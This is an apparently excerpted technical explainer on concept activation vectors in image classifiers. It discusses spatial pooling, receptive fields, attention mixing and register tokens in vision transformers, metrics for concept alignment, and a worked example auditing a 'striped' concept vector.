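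Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that pooling restricts the choice of vectors so much that different methods arrive at similar ones. They conclude that pooling improves TCAV explanations. The lower scores for primates support this, since a vector for dogs shouldn't respond much to features that all furry animals share. The similarity between the methods' vectors is weaker evidence, because they could all be wrong in the same way. The test also covers only one concept, and nobody knows exactly what each class's score should be.

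### When the concept includes a place

Some concepts are defined by where they appear. For example, many photographs of skin lesions have dark corners because they were taken through a circular opening. Suppose a layer has a 3 × 3 grid and one channel for darkness. A flattened vector could have a weight of 1 in each corner and −0.8 at the other five positions. An image with a darkness of 5 in each corner and 0 elsewhere scores 20, while an image with the same darkness at four other positions, such as in a large lesion, scores −16. Both images have a total darkness of 20, so any pooled vector for this layer would give them the same score.

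Nicolson and colleagues used spatial norms to check the concept vectors in their melanoma network. The norms for medical features were highest in the centre, as expected for photographs centred on the lesion. In the earlier layers, the norms for "dark corners" were highest in the corners. This pattern weakened in later layers, where the probes' accuracy also fell, so an earlier layer may be a better choice for a concept defined by its location.

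The norms for "dark borders" were high mainly at the top, although borders can be dark on any side. Nicolson and colleagues therefore flipped the example images at random, horizontally, vertically or both, and retrained the vectors. Flipping is a compromise between flattening and pooling, because it encourages similar weights on opposite sides but still allows different weights in the centre and at the edges.

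After the change, the probes for dark corners, dark borders and rulers were all more accurate, and their TCAV scores were significant in more layers. But the norms for dark borders became only slightly more even. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the network itself represents dark borders unevenly. They would have missed this if they had pooled the vectors from the start.

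## Does an activation at one position describe that part of the image?

For a 224-pixel image, ResNet-50's last convolutional layer outputs a 7 × 7 grid of activations, so a concept map made from it has 49 values, one for each 32-pixel-wide square of the image. The matching assumption's fourth claim is that each value describes its own square. But each activation in this layer has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, so even the one in the top left corner can depend on pixels in the bottom right.

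A row of five positions shows how information spreads. Suppose a filter averages each value with its two neighbours, counting anything beyond the edge as zero, and the network applies it twice:

- original: (0, 0, 9, 0, 0)
- after one layer: (0, 3, 3, 3, 0)
- after two layers: (1, 2, 3, 2, 1)

If the 9 comes from a patch of grass and a horse stands at the far left, the activation over the horse partly reflects the grass. Real filters have learned weights, so they can pass on context strongly or not at all. As in the example, nearby pixels usually have the most influence, which helps explain why many maps are roughly right. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also reports that in some networks the region with real influence starts small and grows during training.

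Enlarging the map to the size of the image makes it look more precise than it is. If two neighbouring cells have the values 8 and 0, smooth enlargement fills the 32 pixels between their centres with values that fall gradually from 8 to 0. The network computed only the two end values, even if the values between them seem to follow the edge of an object. A steeple ten pixels wide will appear as a blob several times its width. Earlier layers have finer grids and smaller receptive fields, but a concept vector there may not detect the concept as well.

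### When covering the tail doesn't change the tail colour

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the concept predictions of concept bottleneck models depend on pixels outside the concept's region. These models first predict concepts such as wing colour, then classify the image from those predictions alone. In one test, the researchers blacked out part of the image and recorded how much a concept's predicted probability changed.

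| Images | Concept's own region covered | Another concept's region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, with concepts for body parts | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes, with concepts for objects | 0.144 | 0.095 |

When Raman and colleagues covered parts of birds, it made almost no difference which part they covered. In one example, they hid the tail and the model still predicted the tail's colour. They conclude that the model used the head or body to predict it.

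This could happen in two ways. Activations over the body might count as evidence for the tail's colour, in which case a concept map would highlight the body and reveal the problem. Or the activations over the tail might contain information about the body, in which case the map would highlight the tail and look correct. Only the second contradicts the fourth claim, and the test can't distinguish them because it measures the final prediction rather than the activations.

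Raman and colleagues also found an effect that correlations between body parts can't explain. They generated images with a triangle or a square at each of several fixed locations, choosing each shape independently so that one gave no clue to the others. They then searched for the changes to pixels outside a location that most altered the network's prediction for that location. In networks with three to seven layers, these changes moved the prediction by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by over 0.9 in the deepest networks. The deepest networks were just as vulnerable when they kept the receptive field the same size, so depth itself seems to matter.

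The search could set the outside pixels to values that no real image would have. Among dataset images that shared the same value for a concept, the largest difference in the prediction for that concept averaged only 0.06 for images with eight shapes, provided that training had included at least half of the possible combinations. For the birds and everyday scenes, it averaged 0.14. Distant pixels can therefore control a prediction in the search but have little effect on it in ordinary images.

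### How transformers mix positions

A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers called a patch token. A 224 × 224 pixel image split into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 tokens. Many models add a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information for classifying the whole image.

The tokens exchange information through self-attention. In each layer, every token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the network takes the dot product of its query with every token's key and converts the results into positive weights α that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted average of the values to the token:

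new token i = token i + Σ_j α_ij × value j

Suppose a patch of sky has a score of 0 for stripes and a patch of zebra has a score of 10. If 30% of the sky token's attention goes to the zebra token, and the zebra token's value vector preserves its stripe score, the sky's score rises to 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. A concept map would then show faint stripes in the sky. A single attention layer can move information between patches any distance apart, whereas a convolutional network needs several layers to move it across the image.

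The update adds to the old token instead of replacing it, so information about the original patch can survive. Nicolson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that transformers keep enough of this information for a CAV to depend on position. They retrained ViT-B/16 on the version of Elements that has classes such as "striped triangles on the left". As in ResNet-50, vectors learned from objects on the left had different TCAV scores from those learned from objects on the right. The differences were much smaller than in ResNet-50, possibly because of mixing. However, Nicolson and colleagues compared only these two architectures, and they call for more extensive experiments.

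### Background tokens that describe the whole image

In some transformers, a few patch tokens lose much of their connection to their own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found such tokens in DINOv2, a family of models trained on unlabelled images. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of the patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens appeared mostly in plain background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

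To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on one token at a time. The table shows their accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary token | Long token |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the token's position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Classify the whole image: aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Classify the whole image: cars | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| Classify the whole image: ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% |

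The long tokens contained less information about their position but much more about what the picture showed. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognise patches with little useful information and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. A concept map for "aircraft" could therefore have a bright spot on empty sky.

These tokens can also distort a ranking. In a grid of 256 tokens, 2% is about five tokens. If each is ten times as long as an ordinary token, together they can affect the average as much as 50 ordinary ones. Scaling every token to the same length before averaging would reduce their influence, but they still wouldn't describe the sky.

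Darcet and colleagues solved this by training the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the model discards at the end. The registers gave the network another place to store global information, and the long patch tokens disappeared in all three kinds of model they tested. On one dataset, a method that finds objects from patch features scored 55.4 using DINOv2 with registers, up from 35.3 without them. Using OpenCLIP, which is trained on captioned images, the method's score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

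Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and also found long tokens in several smaller models. In one of these, OpenCLIP-B, classifying ImageNet pictures from a single long token was 69% accurate, compared with 59% from an ordinary token. But the smallest DINOv2 model they tested had no clear outliers, and transformers that shrink their grids as they process an image behaved differently. In one such transformer, PVT-b2, long tokens gave lower accuracy than ordinary ones, 64% against 69%. A long token is therefore a reason to check a map, but its length alone doesn't show what it contains.

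### What registers leave unsolved

Registers clean up the patch tokens, but they can also separate those tokens from the model's output. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the last attention layer, they made the class token (CLS) attend only to the patches, then compared its output with the normal one. The two matched closely in the two smaller models but not in the two larger ones. In the largest, attending only to the registers gave a closer match than attending only to the patches. For one picture, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, so the two were almost exactly at right angles. In a model like this, a concept map of the patches can look clean and still reveal little about the information behind the classification.

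*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows how to add registers to an already trained model by editing the activations of the neurons that create the long tokens. But *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) argues that the tokens' length is not the root cause. It reports that background patches can resemble the class token more than the object's patches do, even after registers reduce the number of long tokens. It attributes this to self-attention, which lets the model use background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image.

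In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) traced one way that global information gets into the patches. In a large DINOv2 model, they identified background patches that received more of the class token's attention than any patch on the object. Around layer 15, these patches gave about 40% of their own attention to the class token. The length of their vectors rose sharply only around layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them after that.

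The order suggests a cause, and Ma and colleagues tested it by limiting how much patches could attend to the class token, while still letting the class token attend to the patches. With no limit, the affected tokens had an average length of 523. A limit of 0.1 reduced this to 173, and blocking the connection completely reduced it to 124, a fall of 76%. The average length of tokens on the object fell only from 57 to 51. The change also improved performance on several tasks that use patch features, without retraining.

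Even with the connection blocked, the affected tokens were still more than twice as long as ordinary background tokens, so reading the class token directly can't fully explain their length. Patches can also take global information from one another. Ma and colleagues note that registers may not be enough for very large models, since DINOv3's training added another method to protect patch features.

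### Most of the object can look like background

Not all tokens on an object show the concept. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored every token by its dot product with a concept vector. They then compared tokens inside human-labelled regions with tokens from images without the concept. They excluded the background of images that contained the concept, because self-attention could have carried the concept there.

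In OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs, separation was best in the middle layers, but even there only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept's region scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. Most images with a concept still had at least one token above that level. Extreme scores were more reliable than moderate ones. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, both the "animal" and "person" vectors gave the dog fairly high scores, but only the "animal" vector gave extreme scores. Goldberg and colleagues call tokens with extreme scores SuperActivators.

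They explain the pattern with a simplified model of attention. If s_i is token i's concept score, one layer changes it to

s_i + λ × Σ_j α_ij × s_j

where the weight α_ij is proportional to e^(γ × s_i × s_j), and λ and γ are positive constants. High-scoring tokens therefore pay the most attention to other high-scoring tokens. For example, with λ = γ = 1, take 100 tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 98 zeros. After one layer, the scores are about 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.57, while the gap between the second and the rest has grown only to 1.13. After many layers, attention concentrates so heavily on the most extreme tokens that the relative differences among the high scores shrink again. In real models, removing attention heads that behave like this reduced the gap between the top tokens and the rest more than removing random heads did. The theory doesn't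 explain why some tokens start with higher scores.

### Ranking by the average or by the strongest position

Goldberg and colleagues then tested which summary of the token scores best detects whether an image contains a concept. The table gives F1 scores on three image collections for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a language model that can take images as input. F1 combines the share of flagged images that contain the concept with the share of concept images that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

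| Method | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Class token | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Average over tokens | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Strongest token | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

Using the strongest token also worked best on three collections of text, and the advantage held across other models and most kinds of concept vector. The exception was vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn directions without concept labels and allow only a few to be active at once. How far into the extreme scores the threshold was set mattered much less for these vectors.

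Goldberg and colleagues still used the strongest token, but varied the threshold it had to pass to see how few tokens carried reliable evidence. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of tokens from inside labelled regions were above the threshold. Lowering the threshold included more genuine tokens but also more false ones.

These results matter for ranking because an average includes every weak and misleading token. Suppose a small dog covers four of an image's 196 tokens. Those tokens score 10, 3, 1 and 1, and the rest score 0, so the average is 15 / 196, or about 0.08. If images are ranked by average, an image without a dog that scores 0.1 everywhere ranks above the dog image. Ranking by the strongest token puts the dog image first, because its highest score is 10 and the other image's is 0.1.

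We compute the score at each position before pooling, so all the evidence has to come from the same token. For small objects, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues instead suggested pooling by the highest value in each activation map, which can combine one channel's peak on the dog with another's peak on a tree.

Ranking images by their maximum also has a weakness, because a single falsely high token can put an image at the top, and this is more likely in images with more tokens. If each token in an image without the concept independently had a 2% chance of passing a threshold, 98% of such images with 196 tokens would have at least one false alarm. The threshold therefore has to be much stricter than it would be for a single token, and Goldberg and colleagues chose theirs using labelled images. A background token could also score highest only because its vector is long. Averaging the strongest five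 or ten positions might be a sensible compromise, though it would again disadvantage very small objects.

F1 measures detection, so Goldberg and colleagues' results support using the maximum to find every photograph that contains stripes, but not to find the photographs with the most stripes.

### Comparing maps with outlines

Strong tokens can also improve heatmaps. Goldberg and colleagues averaged the SuperActivators in each image and explained the image's similarity to that average instead of to the CAV. Across nine heatmap methods, the maps made with the CAV had F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.49 against outlines drawn by people in COCO, and using the average matched or improved the score for every method. They used only images that contained the concept and had at least one SuperActivator, so the test doesn't show how the maps behave when the concept is absent.

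Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, did check an absent concept. They used a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, that has a convolutional image network. They started each concept vector from CLIP's representation of a phrase instead of from example images, then adjusted the vectors so that the concept scores reproduced CLIP's classifications. They drew each map by applying a vector at every position of a 7 × 7 grid, and compared the maps with outlines of indigo buntings, which are blue birds.

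| Measure | "A blue-gray body" | "A red face" |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest position is on the bird | 96.7% | 1.7% |
| Share of the map's brightness on the bird | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| Overlap of the brightest 10% with the bird | 0.42 | 0.02 |

The map for the correct concept nearly always had its peak on the bird, although about half of its brightness was elsewhere. This is good evidence that a coarse map can locate an object, but weaker evidence that the map located a blue-gray body, because a vector for "bird" could have done equally well. The test covered one species and two concepts, and included no comparison with simply choosing the centre of each photograph. Ozdemir and colleagues also reduced the outlines to the 7 × 7 grid, so the map's blurred edges don't lower its scores.

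On a wider range of concepts, patch-level maps are less accurate but still useful. *ConceptScope* (2025) tested such maps from a sparse autoencoder on 2,000 photographs with outlines for 150 categories. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.40, where a perfect map would score 1. Attention maps from two models that combine images with text scored 0.30 and 0.10. The autoencoder's maps were best for large regions such as lakes.

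Small parts seem to be harder for transformers. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) applied an automatic concept-discovery method to convolutional networks and transformers. In a transformer, a few colour or texture concepts, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, appeared in the right place, but concepts for parts and poses that had clear locations in convolutional networks did not. Removing concepts from the patch tokens also barely changed the prediction, because the classifier used a class token that had already collected its information. *ConEx* describes mapping individual concepts in transformers as an open challenge.

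## How can the match be measured and improved?

A probe's accuracy is weak evidence that its vector follows the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes that were 74% accurate even though the training data contained no examples of the concept. They therefore proposed three other measures and used them to compare several ways of learning vectors for objects in a late layer of ResNet50.

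### Three measures of concept alignment

Hard accuracy is a probe's accuracy after the backgrounds have changed. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that don't contain the concept, then counted how many the probe still classified correctly:

hard accuracy = (altered images for which v · a + b is on the correct side of zero) / (all altered images)

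The "horse" vector (0.6, 0.8) has one channel for horses and one for grass. If b is −5, a horse in a pasture with activations (5, 8) scores 9.4 − 5 = 4.4, so the probe detects it. The same horse pasted onto a street might have activations (5, 0). It would then score 3 − 5 = −2, and the probe would miss it.

The mask share uses outlines that people have drawn around the object. It is the share of a concept map's positive values that fall inside the outline, averaged over images:

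mask share = average of [Σ m(h, w) × φ⁺(h, w) / Σ φ⁺(h, w)]

Here m is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it. φ⁺ is the position's contribution, including its part of the constant b, with negative values set to zero. If four positions contribute 3, 1, 0 and −2, and the object covers only the first, the share is 3 / 4 = 0.75. Doubling every contribution wouldn't change the share, so the measure can compare vectors whose scores are on different scales.

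Researchers have used a similar measure, relevance mass accuracy, for ordinary heatmaps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) adds a check that negative values fall mainly outside the outline, because the mask share does not measure where they fall.

The third measure, augmentation robustness, uses changes that leave the concept in place. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues flipped images horizontally, turned them grey, added noise or replaced their backgrounds. If Δa is the resulting change in the activations and v has length one, then

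robustness = 1 − average of [|v · Δa| / ‖Δa‖]

The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the vector and the change. Moving the horse from the pasture to the street changes the activations by (0, −8). For the vector (0.6, 0.8), the fraction is 6.4 / 8 = 0.8 and the robustness is 0.2. For (1, 0), which represents horses alone, the fraction is 0 and the robustness is 1.

### How the vectors compare

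The table gives average results for vectors trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. The last column shows robustness to new backgrounds.

| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Mask share | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, flattened | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means, flattened | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Mask-trained, flattened | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
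| Mixed, flattened | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Mask-trained, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so the flattened classifier vector's advantage over guessing falls from 33 percentage points to 5 when the backgrounds change. Pooling improves the classifier vector on every measure in the table, but raises its hard accuracy only to 0.571. The pooled mask-trained vector has the highest hard accuracy, although it misclassifies about 39% of the altered images.

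The difference of means has the lowest hard accuracy and mask share in both halves of the table. It also gained little from more training images, while classifier and mask-trained vectors kept improving up to 250 images of each kind. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain this with an example in which a misleading feature appears in 99 of 100 concept images. The one image without it hardly changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that image. They still recommend the difference of means when there are few examples.

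A vector can be robust because it is insensitive to everything, including the concept, so we need to read robustness alongside accuracy. This layer has 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid for a standard image, or 100,352 activations. In that many dimensions, a random vector has an average absolute cosine of about 0.0025 with any given change, so its expected robustness is 0.9975, which is higher than any of the flattened vectors scored on any of the four changes.

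### Pasted backgrounds and small objects

We can't expect a vector to find an object that the network barely registers, so a low hard accuracy on pasted images may be due to the network rather than the vector. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 networks on cut-out objects pasted onto backgrounds from photographs of other classes. The networks' accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the most dissimilar backgrounds than on the most similar ones. On plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, it was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs.

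Bersch and colleagues found that in some wrong final predictions by one transformer, ViT-B/16, many patches still pointed to the right object. In such cases, a concept map might find an object that a score for the whole image misses.

We can separate the effect of pasting from the effect of the new scene by also pasting objects onto backgrounds from images of the same class. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with nine broad classes, such as dogs and vehicles. ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the original images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% when objects were pasted onto same-class backgrounds from other images, and to 76.3% with backgrounds from random classes. So about 14 of the 20 points lost were not due to a mismatched background.

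An automatic tool cut out the objects, and cleaner outlines might reduce the damage from pasting. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used only random backgrounds, so some of the fall from 0.829 to 0.551 may come from pasting. The comparison between vectors is more reliable, because pasting affects the images used for all of them.

The mask share is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image the object covers. If an object covers 15% of the image, a map that is equally bright everywhere has a mask share of 0.15. The classifier vector's 0.161 could be good if the objects are small, or no better than an even map if they are larger. Dividing each image's mask share by the fraction of the image that the object covers would correct for this. A result of 1 would be no better than an even map, and 2 would mean that the object is on average twice as bright as the whole image.

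### Training a vector on outlines

An ordinary probe learns only whether the object is somewhere in the image. A mask-trained vector also learns from where it is. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues shrank each outline to the size of the layer's grid, then looked for the weights that minimise

−average of [m × log σ(φ) + (1 − m) × log(1 − σ(φ))]

where φ is the contribution of one position, and σ turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. The average covers every position in every image. If φ is 2, the probability is 0.88. This costs 0.13 if the position is on the horse but 2.13 if it is on the grass, so the training reduces the weights that make grass score highly. In effect, the pasture around each horse becomes a set of negative examples.

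The main drawback is that accuracy on ordinary photographs falls from 0.848 to 0.728 for pooled vectors. Part of the lost accuracy probably came from useful background cues, but mask-trained vectors also replace some distinctive features, such as a car's wheels, with ones spread across the whole object. The method requires outlines and doesn't suit concepts without a location, such as "taken in black and white". Its mask share is high partly because it was trained for that goal, so its hard accuracy is better evidence that it follows the object.

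Another weakness of flattened mask-trained vectors is that they seem to share something unrelated to their individual concepts. Vectors for different objects had an average cosine similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for flattened classifier vectors. With pooling, the mask-trained average fell to 0.055.

A mixed vector combines the two approaches:

v_mix = β × (classifier vector) + (1 − β) × (mask-trained vector)

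Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues set β to 0.5. For example, if the classifier vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the mask-trained vector is (1, 0), the mixture is (0.8, 0.4), or (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length one. The concept score is now 0.89 for a horse on a beach, while an empty pasture still scores 0.45 because the mixture keeps some weight on grass. The classifier vector alone ranks the pasture above the horse.

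In the table, the pooled mixed vector is as accurate as the pooled classifier vector on ordinary images and scores better on the other three measures, but its hard accuracy is still lower than the mask-trained vector's. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained on both goals at once, which can find directions that no mixture of the two vectors would give. Joint training was hard to optimise, and the pooled result had a hard accuracy of only 0.547.

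Drawing outlines for every image is slow. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes a concept bottleneck model that can learn from outlines on any fraction of its training images, and from concept and class labels on the rest.

### Learning from segments instead of whole images

*ConEx*, which Elisha, Barkan and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, removes everything outside the outline before learning the vector, rather than using the outline to train where the vector responds.

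To find concepts, the method uses a language model to suggest attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model called GroundedSAM to look for them in the images. Elisha and colleagues kept attributes that appeared in at least 15% of a class's images and passed a test of how much of the object they covered. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. Each concept's vector is the difference between the mean activation of 100 segments that show the concept and that of 100 segments that show other concepts.

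A convolutional network needs a full grid of numbers, so when we cut out a segment, we have to fill the area around it. Suppose an evenly lit beak has a brightness of 5, and we fill the area around it with black, which has a brightness of 0. An edge filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right one then gives 0 − 5 = −5 at the beak's right boundary. The network responds to an edge that the cutting created, and the concept vector may include that edge as part of the concept.

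*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) introduced layer masking, which passes the mask through the network along with the image and, at each layer, discards the outputs that depend only on hidden input. ConEx adopts this and fills the pixels around the segment with the average of their visible neighbours, but only in the first convolutional layer. In the example, the neighbours are all 5, so the edge filter gives 0. With this masking, the surroundings can't affect the segment's activations as they do in a whole photograph.

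This should make it easier to learn a vector for the beak alone. But when we use the vector to rank or map ordinary photographs, each activation still includes information from outside its own part of the image.

For transformers, Elisha and colleagues process the whole image and average the middle-layer patch tokens that overlap the segment. By that layer, self-attention may already have mixed information from the background into these tokens.

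### What ConEx's scores measure

To check a vector, Elisha and colleagues propose the vector-concept match, or VCM. It is the average cosine similarity between the vector and the activations of new segments that show the concept:

VCM = average of [(v · a) / (‖v‖ × ‖a‖)]

ConEx's vectors averaged 0.68 in ResNet50, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for three other methods that discover concepts automatically. In the transformer ViT-B, ConEx's vectors averaged 0.53, compared with 0.34 to 0.42 for the other three.

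VCM uses only segments that contain the concept, so it doesn't measure whether the vector separates them from other segments. Suppose striped segments have activations of (8, 6) and plain ones (6, 8). The average of the two groups points along (0.71, 0.71). This vector has a VCM of 0.99 for stripes, but its similarity to plain segments is also 0.99. The difference of means, (0.71, −0.71), separates the groups perfectly but has a VCM of 0.14.

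The choice of negatives can therefore raise VCM without making the vector more specific. Elisha and colleagues report that concept quality improved when they avoided negative concepts similar to the target. In the example, replacing the plain segments with less similar ones at (0, 2) gives a difference of (8, 4), whose VCM is 0.98. Less similar negatives raise the score automatically, but they may also leave in the vector features that stripes share with similar textures.

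The score also depends on whether it is computed from pooled or flattened vectors. Pooling tends to raise a cosine because it removes differences between positions. Elisha and colleagues scored ConEx with its pooled vector but generally left the competing methods as originally implemented, so a competing method scored with flattened vectors would be at a disadvantage.

Another test compared vectors learned from segments with vectors learned from whole images. The average VCM across three convolutional networks was 0.68 for segments and 0.59 for whole images. This supports using segments, but the test images were also segments, which favours vectors learned from them. The whole-image version still scored higher than the three competing methods, so using segments can't explain all of ConEx's lead.

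### ConEx against Visual-TCAV

Elisha and colleagues also replaced ConEx's vectors with ones made by Visual-TCAV's procedure, keeping the rest of ConEx the same. They evaluated the final heatmaps for ResNet50 using insertion and deletion. Insertion reveals pixels in order of their brightness on the heatmap and measures how quickly the class score rises, so higher is better. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, and lower is better.

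| Vectors used | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.21 | 8.34 |
| Visual-TCAV | 56.98 | 10.61 |

Both methods pool their vectors, so pooling doesn't give ConEx an advantage here. But Visual-TCAV learns its vectors from whole images against random photographs, while ConEx uses segments for both sets. Better results could come from the cropping, the layer masking or the choice of negatives. The concepts also favour ConEx. Visual-TCAV's users choose their own examples, and a texture such as "striped" can fill a whole image, but a photograph chosen to show a "yellow beak" usually shows the rest of the bird too.

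Insertion and deletion also don't test whether the vectors match their names. The final heatmap is the sum of the maps for all of a class's concepts, each first combined with a separate estimate of which activations mattered to the class. If we swapped the names "yellow beak" and "black eye", the heatmap and both scores would stay the same. The comparison shows only that ConEx's vectors help find pixels that matter to the network.

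A study with 58 people comes closer to testing meaning. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to find the matching concept among five from the same class, picking up to three or none. Their selection accuracy was 72% with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% with two other methods. The study didn't include Visual-TCAV.

### An audit of a "striped" vector

Suppose we want to search 1,000 holiday photographs for stripes, and 200 of them show striped clothes, deckchairs, zebras or tigers. We have learned a vector for stripes from a late layer of ResNet-50, and it is 95% accurate on held-out images. The results below are invented to show how we could check the vector.

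We start by varying the negatives to test whether the vector represents stripes or something that accompanies them. We relearn the vector using several sets of random photographs as negatives, then using plain versions of the striped objects, such as plain shirts and deckchairs. According to Delzer and Bender, the plain versions help because the vector is less likely to pick up a class's other features when all the examples come from that class. If vectors learned from different random sets have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each other, but only 0.60 with the vector learned from plain versions, the kind of negative matters. The photographs that move furthest in the ranking may show why. If beach scenes drop, for example, the original vector probably represented beaches too. Schnoor and colleagues also treat the concept images as a random sample, so we should redraw those as well.

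Next we compare the rankings from a flattened and a pooled vector to test whether the vector represents the concept in the same way at every position. Suppose a photograph with a striped deckchair on the right ranks 30th with the pooled vector and 640th with the flattened one. The difference could come from position or from the flattened vector's extra noise, so we mirror the photograph and score it again. If it rises to 45th with the flattened vector and its pooled rank hardly changes, the flattened vector scores stripes higher on the left, and we would use the pooled vector. If the pooled rank also changed a lot, the activations themselves would depend on position, and pooling wouldn't be enough.

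We then look beyond the top of the pooled ranking to test whether the concept has a single direction. Suppose we divide the ranking into tenths of 100 photographs each. The first tenth contains 95 striped photographs, the second 60 and the third 15. After that the numbers are small, but the last tenth contains ten. If those ten are all tigers, the layer may represent stripes in more than one direction. The plain photographs near the top are just as useful, because they can reveal what else the vector responds to. It helps to label the photographs without knowing their ranks, so that we don't see stripes just because we expect them.

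To check the maps, we outline the stripes in 50 photographs and calculate the mask share. If the mask share is 0.50 and the stripes cover 20% of the image on average, the map is about 2.5 times as bright on the stripes as a uniform map would be. We then repeat this with a vector for an unrelated concept, such as "dotted", as Ozdemir and colleagues did with "a red face" on blue birds. If "dotted" scores just as well, the maps may only be highlighting prominent objects.

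We should outline the stripes and not the whole zebra, because an outline of the whole animal would count a peak on the wrong body part as a match. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found such errors in maps of bird parts. When all the images of a species shared the same concept labels, the map's peak was near the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head identifies the species so well that the model had come to use it in place of the other parts.

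A low mask share has two possible causes. The vector may respond to something besides stripes, or the activations outside the outline may contain information about the stripes inside it. Suppose the map is bright on the sand next to a striped deckchair. We can edit the photograph to make the deckchair plain and draw the map again. If the sand stays bright, the vector probably responds to sand. If it goes dark, the activations over the sand depended on the stripes.

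Replacing backgrounds also tests whether the vector responds to stripes. We cut out striped and plain objects and paste each one onto two backgrounds, one from a similar scene and one from a random scene without stripes. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) keeps the object's size and position the same in each pair, so that only the background differs. We count how often a striped object ranks above a plain one. Suppose this is 96% for the original photographs, 84% on similar backgrounds and 81% on random ones. Pasting lowers the figure by 12 points, but changing the scene lowers it by only 3 more, so the vector relies little on the background. If the figure for random backgrounds were 60%, the vector would rely heavily on the background. This test can't detect cues within the object, such as the shape of a zebra, so the plain objects should include horses as well as shirts.

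Finally, we repeat the audit in two or three other layers. Probe accuracy isn't enough to choose between layers, since Nicolson and colleagues trained accurate "striped" probes that gave conflicting TCAV results. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also suspect that later layers can give more accurate probes whose vectors match the concept less well. Repeating the audit tests again whether stripes have a single direction, since the tigers may join the other striped photographs in one layer but not in another. Earlier layers take in less of the surroundings, so comparing layers also tests whether each activation represents its own part of the image. If an earlier layer gives a map that doesn't highlight the sand but ranks the photographs less well, we can use that layer for the maps and the later one for the ranking, as long as we don't present the maps as an explanation of the ranks.
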